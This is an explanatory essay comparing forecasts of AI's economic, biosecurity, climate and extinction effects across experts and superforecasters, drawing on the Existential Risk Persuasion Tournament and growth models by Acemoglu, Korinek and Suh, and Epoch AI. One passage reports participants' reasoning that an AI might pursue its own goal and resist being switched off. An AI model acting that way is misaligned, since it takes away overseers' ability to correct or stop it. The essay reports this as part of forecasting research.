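# Why domain experts and AI researchers forecast AI's effects on the economy, biosecurity, climate and human survival differently

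## The disagreement and three possible explanations

Economists, biosecurity specialists, climate researchers and people who build artificial intelligence have published forecasts of AI's effects on the problems they study, and their forecasts often differ widely. On economic growth, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, with default settings, projects that world output will be growing by 30% a year by 2035. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists both figures among fourteen forecasts.

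Part of the gap between the two figures comes from what they measure. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Epoch's covers all output, including whatever a huge build-up of computing equipment would produce. Another part of the gap arises because Epoch's 30% is a model's output. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said that it is not a personal prediction for the United States over the next ten years.

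Three explanations for such gaps are worth testing. Forecasters may start from different historical records, make different assumptions about how much AI will do without human help, or answer different questions.

### Who the forecasters are

A domain expert is someone who has done research or professional work on the problem being discussed, such as an economist on growth or a virologist on epidemics. An AI researcher builds or studies AI systems at a company or university. Some surveys use a wider group, AI specialists, which includes AI policy researchers as well as staff of AI companies. Superforecasters are generalists who made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments.

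One large survey shows how organisers choose people to fit these labels. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited economists who had published on AI and economics, spoken at major conferences on that subject, or held faculty posts in the top 100 economics departments. They recruited AI industry staff from organisations that develop the most advanced models, and policy researchers from American think tanks and research institutions. They also included superforecasters and members of the public.

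The two groups overlap, so an economist who publishes on AI counts as an economist in that survey but could count as an AI researcher in another. Profession also doesn't determine what someone forecasts. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled a scenario in which machines can do all work within twenty years, and growth in it reaches about 18% a year, much closer to Epoch's figure than to Acemoglu's. On the AI side, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-authored the Epoch model and co-founded the company Mechanize, used economists' own growth theory to argue that explosive growth is possible. He did so at a Stanford seminar in October 2025, according to Alma Mater's account of the event, *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*.

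### Base rates, autonomy and framing

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point. If growth has stayed between 2% and 3% a year for most of the time since the Second World War, a forecaster who knows nothing else about next year should start with that range. Besiroglu told the Stanford audience that when leading growth economists were asked about the coming century, they mostly expected growth of around 2% a year, with 90% confidence ranges from 1% to 4%.

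The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable is called the reference class, and a different class can give a different base rate. In one of the forecasts on Cunningham's list, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points if its gains match those of electricity in 1920s Europe, or by about 0.8 points if they match those of the American digital wave of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Looking further back widens the range again, because growth was very slow for millennia and then sped up. A forecaster who uses that whole record as the reference class has a precedent for acceleration that the postwar decades do not supply.

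Autonomy is the degree to which AI carries out whole tasks or projects without a person directing or completing them. Karger and colleagues wrote three scenarios for 2030 that differ mainly in how autonomous AI is. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance software engineer, along with paralegals and customer service agents, and it can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract for it. Two people who both say they expect "powerful AI" can therefore mean systems as different as those in the slow and rapid scenarios.

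Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, can lag years behind capability. The organisers told respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work might delay diffusion.

Framing is the choice and wording of the question, including which outcomes it counts, and is separate from the forecaster's beliefs about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from a survey of AI experts that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2025. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts have aged, but the 69-year gap still shows how differently experts can answer two questions that sound similar. The question about labour also requires the economy to put the capability to work. Framing matters just as much when a question concerns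 harm. AI's net impact is its benefits minus its harms on one outcome, compared with a world without the AI advance. If AI helps to cut emissions elsewhere, a climate researcher asked about the electricity that data centres consume will give a gloomier answer than one asked about AI's net impact.

Forecasts often differ in whether they are conditional. An unconditional forecast includes the forecaster's own view of how fast AI will improve, while a conditional one assumes that AI reaches a stated capability and estimates what would follow. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. The same figure without that condition would be a much stronger claim. A reader who thinks such AI has an even chance of arriving in time, and that growth cannot explode without it, could accept their 50% and still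 hold an unconditional forecast of only 25%.

### A forecast as two scenarios

The relation between the two kinds of forecast fits on one line. Let p be the probability that AI becomes highly capable by the date in question. Then:

forecast = p × (outcome if AI becomes highly capable) + (1 − p) × (outcome if it does not)

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, both expect the economy to grow by 2% a year without highly capable AI. Ana puts the chance of such AI at 10% and thinks it would add 10 percentage points to growth, so her overall forecast is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2, or 3%. Ben puts the chance at 50% and the boost at 2 points, so his is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2, also 3%. A survey that collected only their overall growth forecasts would not show that they disagree about both how likely such AI is and how much it would add to growth.

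Gaps arise as easily as false agreement. Start from Ben's 3% and change one input at a time:

- Cut the probability of highly capable AI from 50% to 10%, and the forecast falls to 2.2%.
- Leave the probability alone and raise the boost from 2 points to Ana's 10, and it jumps to 7%.
- Keep both, but suppose that an ageing workforce would hold growth without such AI to 1%, and it drops to 2%.

Base rates can enter through either of the last two changes, since there are precedents both for ordinary growth and for what a major technology adds to it. Autonomy enters most obviously through p, but it can also enter through the boost if "highly capable" is loose enough for Ana to imagine AI that runs companies while Ben imagines a very good assistant. In that case, their forecasts differ because they interpret the phrase differently, not because they really disagree about economics.

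The framing of a question can change a forecaster's answer even when the inputs stay the same. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that growth will be exactly 2%, so she answers 2% when asked for the single most likely growth rate. When asked for the average of all the outcomes she considers possible, weighted by their chances, she answers 3%. When asked for the chance that growth exceeds 10%, she answers 10%, while Ben, whose headline forecast was the same as hers, answers zero.

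Real surveys supply real values for p. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance. At that probability, two economists whose growth forecasts for the rapid scenario differ by 10 points would differ by only 1.4 points in their overall forecasts, if they agreed on the rest. Low odds on an extreme scenario squeeze the disagreement about it almost out of sight, which is a good reason to ask for conditional forecasts separately. (With three scenarios the formula has three terms instead of two, and the arithmetic is otherwise the same.)

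### What each explanation predicts

If base rates explain the gap between professions, the gap should persist when everyone assumes the same AI capability, and people should cite history in their written reasons. Karger and colleagues report that economists who forecast growth near past trends did cite historical base rates, along with slow adoption and the economic effects of earlier general-purpose technologies. This only partly tests the explanation, because Besiroglu also appeals to history, and to more of it. The explanation would gain support if the groups cited different history and their forecasts varied with the history they cited.

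If the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI's autonomy, the gap should instead shrink once everyone assumes the same AI. Testing this requires specifying precisely what that AI can do. Karger and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people can, which ruled out impressive demonstrations that are too expensive to run. They deliberately left the extent of adoption open. A gap that remains under their scenarios could therefore come from different reference classes or from different views about how AI will spread. These two explanations are hard to separate because people usually base their beliefs about how slowly firms will adopt a technology on how slowly firms adopted earlier ones.

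The effect of framing can be tested within a single profession, where rewording a question should change the answers. The 69-year difference between forecasts on the two automation questions suggests that wording can have this effect. But wording can explain a particular gap between professions only if the groups were asked different questions or interpreted the same question differently.

A fourth possibility, quite likely in some cases, is that the gap reflects who was in the sample. People who expect AI to transform the world have a reason to work at an AI company, and people with strong views are easier to recruit into a survey about them. Extreme forecasts also get more publicity. Twelve of the fourteen forecasts on Cunningham's list put AI's contribution to annual growth at 2.8 points or less, so comparing 0.07 with 30 means comparing the lowest forecast with the highest. If sampling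 explains the gap, recruiting people differently should change it, and opinions should vary more within each profession than between professions. Karger and colleagues did find that the differences between their groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

None of these explanations excludes the others, and a single gap can have several causes.

### A precedent from climate economics

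Splits like this are older than AI forecasting. In 1994 the economist William Nordhaus published a survey of nineteen people, himself included, on what global warming would do to the world economy. Each respondent gave a best guess, along with a low and a high estimate, for three scenarios: warming of 3°C by 2090, of 6°C by 2175, and of 6°C by 2090. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reproduced the answers for the two 2090 scenarios with Nordhaus's permission. The average best guesses for the loss of world output were:

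| Group | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The scientists expected roughly nine times as much damage as the mainstream economists in the milder scenario, and about ten times as much in the harsher one.

These averages come from very few people. One of the three climate scientists declined to give numbers, marvelling that economists would derive economic effects from a single global temperature. The natural scientists' 13.0% appears to be the mean of just two answers, 21% and 5%. The environmental economists' figure depends heavily on one respondent who answered 16.3%, since nobody else outside the natural sciences went above 3%. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, deduce that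 the three respondents who expected losses of more than 3% were the three climate scientists, but the individual answers suggest that one of them was an economist.

Still, everyone in the survey assumed the same amount of warming, while many AI forecasts lack such a shared assumption. The gap therefore can't come from different views of how hot the planet would get, which are the climate counterpart of different views about how capable AI will become. It must come from different beliefs about the effects of that warming, different ideas of what counts as damage, or chance, because the sample was tiny.

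Patt (1997), in *Economists and Ecologists*, notes that Nordhaus did not try to explain the split, and describes two ways of thinking behind it. The scientists concentrated on abrupt and catastrophic responses in natural systems, and pictured tropical diseases spreading. The economists concentrated on people's ability to adapt, and pictured farms in Siberia. Patt himself explains the split by differences in points of reference, readings of uncertainty and discount rates, the rates at which analysts mark down future harms. Discount rates can explain disagreements over climate policy but hardly this gap, because Nordhaus asked about losses at a given date, not their value today.

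The disagreement probably came partly from what people counted as damage. Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents with high damage estimates tended to place more of the damage, such as lost species, outside the standard national accounts. One economist in the survey dismissed the value of species in themselves, saying "I don't care about ants except for drugs." The size of the split also depended on the question. The two groups' best guesses of damage differed by a factor of nine or ten, but in a passage that Keen and colleagues quote, Nordhaus puts the mainstream economists' view of the potential for calamity at about a thirtieth of the natural scientists'. Keen and colleagues treat this as a ratio of expected damages, though it seems to apply only to the worst outcomes.

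Economists' estimates of climate damage rose after Nordhaus's survey. Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed* describes a later survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, whose respondents expected larger and more immediate damage than earlier estimates had suggested. The institute invited only people who had published on climate-related topics in highly ranked economics journals, which excluded most mainstream economists, the group with the lowest estimates in 1994. The rise could therefore reflect changed opinions, the different sample, or both.

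## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked 169 people how likely it was that AI, nuclear war, disease or something else would kill a large part of humanity. Participants debated the question before giving their final answers. Of the participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, biological risk, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. Some of the experts worked at think tanks, so the tournament's "AI experts" are a broader group than AI researchers.

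By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups had worked from the same written definitions, so the gap can't come from differences in the questions, though the groups may still have pictured different things.

### Stages, teams and rewards

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together, to discuss and revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to respond to each other's arguments. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about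 existential risks*, that participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote roughly five million words in total.

All participants answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also answered a random subset of 45 other questions, many about nearer-term developments such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organisers set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. This doesn't work for questions about 2100, because few people care about a bonus they would have to wait 78 years to collect. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential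 risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

They used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and scored well if those predictions were close. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the method in an experiment on questions with known answers. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were as accurate about real events as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither reward. Those questions were short-range, so the experiment can't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100. The long-range medians that the institute mainly reports also come from participants' own forecasts, which the tournament did not directly reward.

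Persuasion had a separate reward. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

### The forecasts

A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, was the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction was a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so a few thousand survivors would still count as extinction. These are the median forecasts of extinction by 2100:

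| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| All causes (all experts) | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The AI figures come from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, and the pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Karger gave the experts' nuclear and non-human figures in the interview. The organisers asked a separate question about all causes combined, so the rows need not add up to the total.

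The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the gap on engineered pathogens was far wider as a ratio. The pathogen comparison is fragile. The organisers and their funders worried that a debate about engineered pathogens would generate dangerous information, so they kept the question out of the tournament and asked it in surveys before and after. Only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey, which supplied the figures in the table. Clancy (2023) still used the forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which weighs the benefits of faster science against its dangers, and treated the tournament as the gold standard for estimates of future biological catastrophe. As Rodriguez pointed out to Karger, Clancy's results depended heavily on which group's forecasts went into the calculation.

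The groups were closer together on catastrophe than on extinction. AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2.13%. For engineered pathogens, biorisk experts gave 3% and superforecasters 0.8%. For all causes combined, experts gave 20% and superforecasters 9%. Unusually, superforecasters gave the higher figure for natural pathogens, 1% compared with biorisk experts' 0.85%. Superforecasters also thought a nuclear catastrophe, at 4%, was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, even though they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction.

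The disagreement about AI also shrank, in relative terms, for later dates. AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%), but the ratio fell to 37 for 2050 and eight for 2100. The high early ratios may be partly due to the difficulty of choosing between one in a million and one in ten thousand, but the pattern also fits a disagreement about timing, in which superforecasters expected the danger to arrive later.

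Nuclear and biological experts are a useful comparison because they are experts who don't work on AI. The organisers sorted experts by whether they worked on the risk in question, on a different one, or on existential risk generally. Williams reports that all of these groups, and the superforecasters, put biological risk below both AI and nuclear war. So experts from other fields did not consider AI the smallest of the three dangers, but the ranking doesn't show whether their estimates of AI risk were closer to the AI experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

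The superforecasters and the experts agreed more about priorities than their probabilities suggest. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was a question about how to spend $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts to prevent catastrophe. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second on that question. Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI risk was underfunded at the margin.

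### What the questions left out

These numbers compare AI with other dangers but do not measure its net effect on disease, climate or anything else, since a forecast of deaths caused by AI leaves out any deaths that AI prevents. If AI speeds up vaccine development, the benefit would lower the forecast for pathogens without being credited to AI. The categories also overlap. Participants named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill people, and an epidemic that began with an AI-designed virus could plausibly be counted under either AI or pathogens.

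The climate questions had little to do with AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists renewable energy and carbon capture among the topics of the questions with known outcomes. Forecasts of how fast those technologies will spread are relevant to future emissions, but they don't separate out AI's contribution. A climate expert who was pessimistic about carbon capture but optimistic about AI could not have expressed that optimism by answering a question about carbon capture.

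### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 did fall from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters also lowered their median.

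Karger was wary of attributing even the experts' change to persuasion. The change was statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats forecasts as independent, and participants had spent months reading each other's. News about growing attention to AI safety might also have reassured people. The gap grew on extinction from engineered pathogens, which the teams did not debate. Superforecasters' forecasts ended at about a tenth of their starting level and the biorisk experts' ended slightly higher than they had started, although half of those experts had dropped out by then.

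Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that the stalemate is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought than if they were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They suggest that people seek such confirmation more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most convinced of AI's dangers were especially extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones, and that they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

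Both observations concern the worried forecasters, but a sceptic who puts extinction at nearly zero is equally safe from embarrassment for the rest of the century, so the mechanism could affect both groups. A forecaster could also hold ordinary short-range views and extreme long-range ones without bias, if the danger comes only from systems that don't exist yet.

The format may have contributed. Participants debated in writing on an online platform, with no moderator to notice when two people were stuck and find out why. Karger watched some of the exchanges and found that they ranged from excellent to something like two ten-year-olds arguing. In one recurring exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and neither would change their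 mind. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained of slow replies, hastily written notes and mostly anonymous teammates.

### Base rates and autonomy in the written reasons

The two groups gave virtually the same answer on asteroid strikes and similar natural hazards. Karger took this as a sign that experts do not simply inflate every small probability. The agreement also fits the base-rate explanation, since these hazards have a long record that forecasters could start from.

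Forecasters can share a historical record and still disagree, as they did about epidemics. The teams disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old death tolls, but they most often settled on a 0.3% to 0.35% chance each year of a disease that would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Yet for natural pathogens, the biorisk experts' median forecast was 8.14% and the superforecasters' was 3.63%. Most forecasters started from roughly the historical rate and lowered it, mainly because of modern medicine, and the superforecasters lowered it much further. The two groups therefore probably disagreed less about the historical record than about how much the world had changed since.

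There is no record of AI catastrophes, so the teams drew on other historical evidence. Those arguing for low forecasts pointed to decades of failed predictions about AI and to how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team remarked that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate the world's raccoons. That argument applies much more to extinction than to catastrophe, which may be one reason the forecasts differed less on catastrophe. Those arguing for high forecasts cited the speed of recent progress, which had often exceeded expert predictions, and the possibility that AI would improve itself.

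In these exchanges, participants discussed AI autonomy mostly in terms of whether people would allow it. Some expected humans to keep AI away from critical systems because giving it control would look too risky, while others expected humans to hand over control because AI would run those systems much more efficiently. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI would have any motive to do harm. Those with higher forecasts often assumed an AI that pursued its own goal and resisted attempts to switch it off, though some of the reasoning concerned people using AI as a tool, for instance in military planning that ends in nuclear war.

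The groups differed much less about how capable AI would become than about extinction risk, where their estimates were eightfold apart. In 2022, the median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively. Karger's team also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-range questions on which their medians were far apart.

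On economic growth, however, AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. People who agree that AI will write bestsellers can still disagree about whether it will transform the economy, or whether it will be allowed to do so.

A survey after the tournament came closer to a direct test. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100:

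| Group | Earlier forecast | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

When everyone assumed AGI, the gap narrowed only from a factor of nine to a factor of six. It should have mostly closed if autonomy, in the sense of raw capability, explained the disagreement. The formula from the first section shows roughly why it didn't. If AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' 0.225% corresponds to a 22.5% chance of AGI by then and a 1% chance of extinction after that. The experts' 2% corresponds to a one-in-three chance of AGI and a 6% chance of extinction after that. With the experts' odds on AGI, the superforecasters' forecast would rise only to about 0.33%, still a sixth of the experts'. Medians don't combine this neatly, but most of the gap seems to have been about what happens once such AI exists.

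The follow-up question was flawed, however, because it asked for the probability of human extinction without naming a cause, whereas the tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI. In the full tournament, without assuming AGI, the superforecasters had put extinction from all causes at 1% and the experts had put it at 6%. These are the same figures as in the right-hand column. If respondents read the later question literally, assuming AGI may hardly have raised their forecasts, and some of the remaining gap would concern dangers other than AI.

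Other versions of the question produced smaller gaps. When the survey defined the change by its economic result, a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak, superforecasters again said 1% and AI experts said 3%. When the deadline was extended to 2200, they said 3% and 5%. Only 23 AI experts answered, but the results suggest that part of the eightfold gap came from different ideas about what counts as powerful AI and how soon it could cause the most harm. None of the versions specified how much control people would hand over to AI, which the teams had argued about at length.

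The biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a hundred times the superforecasters' chance of causing extinction, yet their forecasts for the likely routes to such a disaster were similar or even lower. They expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that killed more than 1,000 people by 2050, against the superforecasters' 0.68. They expected more bioweapon attacks on that scale, 3.4 against 2, but their median for attacks killing more than 100,000 people was zero. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific routes, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. The route questions also stopped at 2050, so they would not have captured any disaster the experts expected in the following half-century.

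### Who took part, and who stayed

The organisers recruited experts through advertisements, their own networks, organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research labs. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample and says "who were your experts?" is a good criticism of the study.

The experts were often young, and many had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which preventing human extinction is a prominent cause. The tournament report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, says that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. One superforecaster complained afterwards that they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in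 machine learning, though each participant saw only a small part of the tournament. If that impression was right, the 3% figure reflects the views of people who study the dangers of AI more than the views of people who build it.

Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three of them declined to take part, telling Karger that they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and that they themselves had better things to do. Their absence would have pushed the superforecasters' median up. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather work on preventing disasters than spend 50 hours forecasting them. If so, a fuller sample would have shown an even wider gap between the two groups.

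People who gave high odds of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high odds of catastrophe from pathogens and nuclear war, which is another reason to suspect that temperament or background matters. Karger thinks this pattern reflects a general belief about how fragile the world is, but it could also arise if forecasters expect AI to make bioweapons and nuclear war more likely.

Another reader of the announcement cites drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring whether anyone changed their mind but a smaller one for the final medians, arguing that those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either. The claim about those who left is a guess. The merged teams were meant to balance the two groups, but the experts who remained would have been increasingly outnumbered.

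Reciprocal scoring gives the sceptics only weak support. The five AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts, a fifth of the group, had a median of 0.24% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, lower than that of the superforecasters as a whole. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasting with each other for years. Anyone who happened to share their views would have found them easier to predict.

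The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) as part of a set of evaluations of the institute's original report. It later used Anthropic's model Claude to compare that report with the journal version. According to this comparison, some changes seemed to reflect the evaluators' comments, but the journal version did not adopt several of their larger suggestions, including more statistical metrics and inference. These additions would matter most for the smallest groups, such as the seven biorisk experts behind the hundredfold gap.

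Participants made their forecasts between June and 31 October 2022, and so finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had seen GPT-3 but none of the later systems that changed many people's minds about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their accuracy so far does not show which group to trust about 2100.

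## Economic growth models and what they assume AI can do

AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought explosive economic growth was far more likely than superforecasters did, but readers can't tell from the answers how much work either group expected AI to do without people. Anyone who builds a growth model has to enter that assumption as a number, which others can change to see how much the forecast depends on it.

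### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's estimate, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, comes from a single multiplication. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that when some tasks get cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly the fall in their cost times their share of total spending. Acemoglu took 20% as the share of American tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them, and 23% as the share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. Labour costs on these tasks fall by 27%, and labour makes up 57% of total costs, so the calculation is:

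0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise TFP by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The journal version of the paper lowers the total to 0.66%. He suspects that this is still too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers the estimate from 0.7% to less than 0.53%.

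The first three of the four numbers implicitly depend on AI's autonomy. The 27% comes from early studies of call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks, who used AI as an assistant. An AI that could finish whole projects unsupervised would expose more tasks, make more of them worth automating and save more on each. Cunningham (2025) complains in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that Acemoglu effectively assumes AI will not improve.

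The effect of relaxing that assumption is easy to calculate:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 50% of tasks exposed, up from 20% | 1.8% |
| Firms automate all exposed tasks, up from 23% | 3.1% |
| Labour costs fall by 80%, up from 27% | 2.1% |
| All three changes | 23% |

Changing any one of the three inputs leaves the total at or below 3.1%, but changing all three raises it more than thirtyfold. Someone who imagines much more autonomous AI has reason to raise all three, and can reach a far higher estimate than Acemoglu's without disputing any of the economics.

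Economists who use this formula disagree about its inputs. Aghion and Bunel read the evidence differently and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces the 27% with 175.1%, a projection from experiments in which professionals worked with AI models of different sizes. Multiplying that by 19.9% of tasks and the 57% labour share gives a gain of about 20% over ten years.

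This last calculation doesn't multiply by 23%, the share of exposed tasks that are worth automating. It also uses a 175% rise in productivity where Acemoglu uses a fall in cost, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who gets 175% more done in an hour costs 64% less per task. With 64% in the formula and the 23% restored, the gain is only 1.7%. The distinction hardly matters for small improvements, since a 27% rise in productivity is a 21% fall in cost, but for large ones it changes the answer several-fold, an early sign that the formula is being applied to bigger changes than it suits.

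### Where the formula stops working

If AI could do every task, firms used it for all of them, and labour costs fell to zero, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 57%, or about 4.6% a year for ten years. No inputs could make it produce growth of 18% or 30% a year.

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. It weights each task by its current share of spending, but those shares change when some tasks become almost free and others don't. The formula also measures only total factor productivity, so it leaves out any extra output from building more machines. That omission is tolerable when machines take over a twentieth of the work. When they take over nearly all of it, the number of workers no longer limits output, which then depends mainly on the supply of machines, and people or other machines can increase that supply.

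In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model automation by ranking tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do each task. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. If complexity has no upper limit, people may always have enough work, and wages can rise forever as long as automation is slow enough. If it has a limit, which Korinek and Suh justify by the finite computing capacity of the human brain, the threshold eventually passes it and machines can do every task.

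In the baseline AGI scenario of *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), AGI arrives in 20 years. Growth reaches about 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85% because a worker is then worth no more than the machine that could do the same job. Economists wrote the model's equations, but the timing follows a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The 20 years matches the upper end of his range for the arrival of AGI, and a faster scenario uses his lower figure of five years.

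According to Cunningham, output in Korinek and Suh's forecast triples over 15 years, so growth averages 7.6% a year, not 18%.

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), starts one step earlier, with investment in computing. More computing power, used more efficiently, raises the share of tasks AI can do until it can do all of them. A crucial input is the amount of computing needed to train an AI that can perform essentially every task in the economy. With the default settings, AI reaches that level in 2034, by which time world output has grown tenfold. Growth accelerates sharply well before then. Depending on the settings, it can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, or be 12% a year when it has automated 40%.

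GATE projects fast growth partly because it assumes an idealised investor. The model calculates what a planner would invest to maximise a typical household's lifetime welfare. For 2025 this was about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output and far more than companies actually invested. Epoch presents the model as a source of qualitative insights, not precise predictions. Erdil does not personally forecast 30% growth, citing longer timelines and uncertainty about the model itself.

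### Feedback and bottlenecks

Two kinds of feedback produce these growth rates. The simpler one comes from reinvesting in capital. Suppose $100 of machines can produce $50 of goods a year with no human help. If the owners reinvest half of that and $5 worth of machines wears out, they finish the year with $120 of machines, and the economy grows by 20% a year for as long as they keep reinvesting at that rate. Today's economy can't grow this way because machines need workers, so a factory that doubles its equipment without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output.

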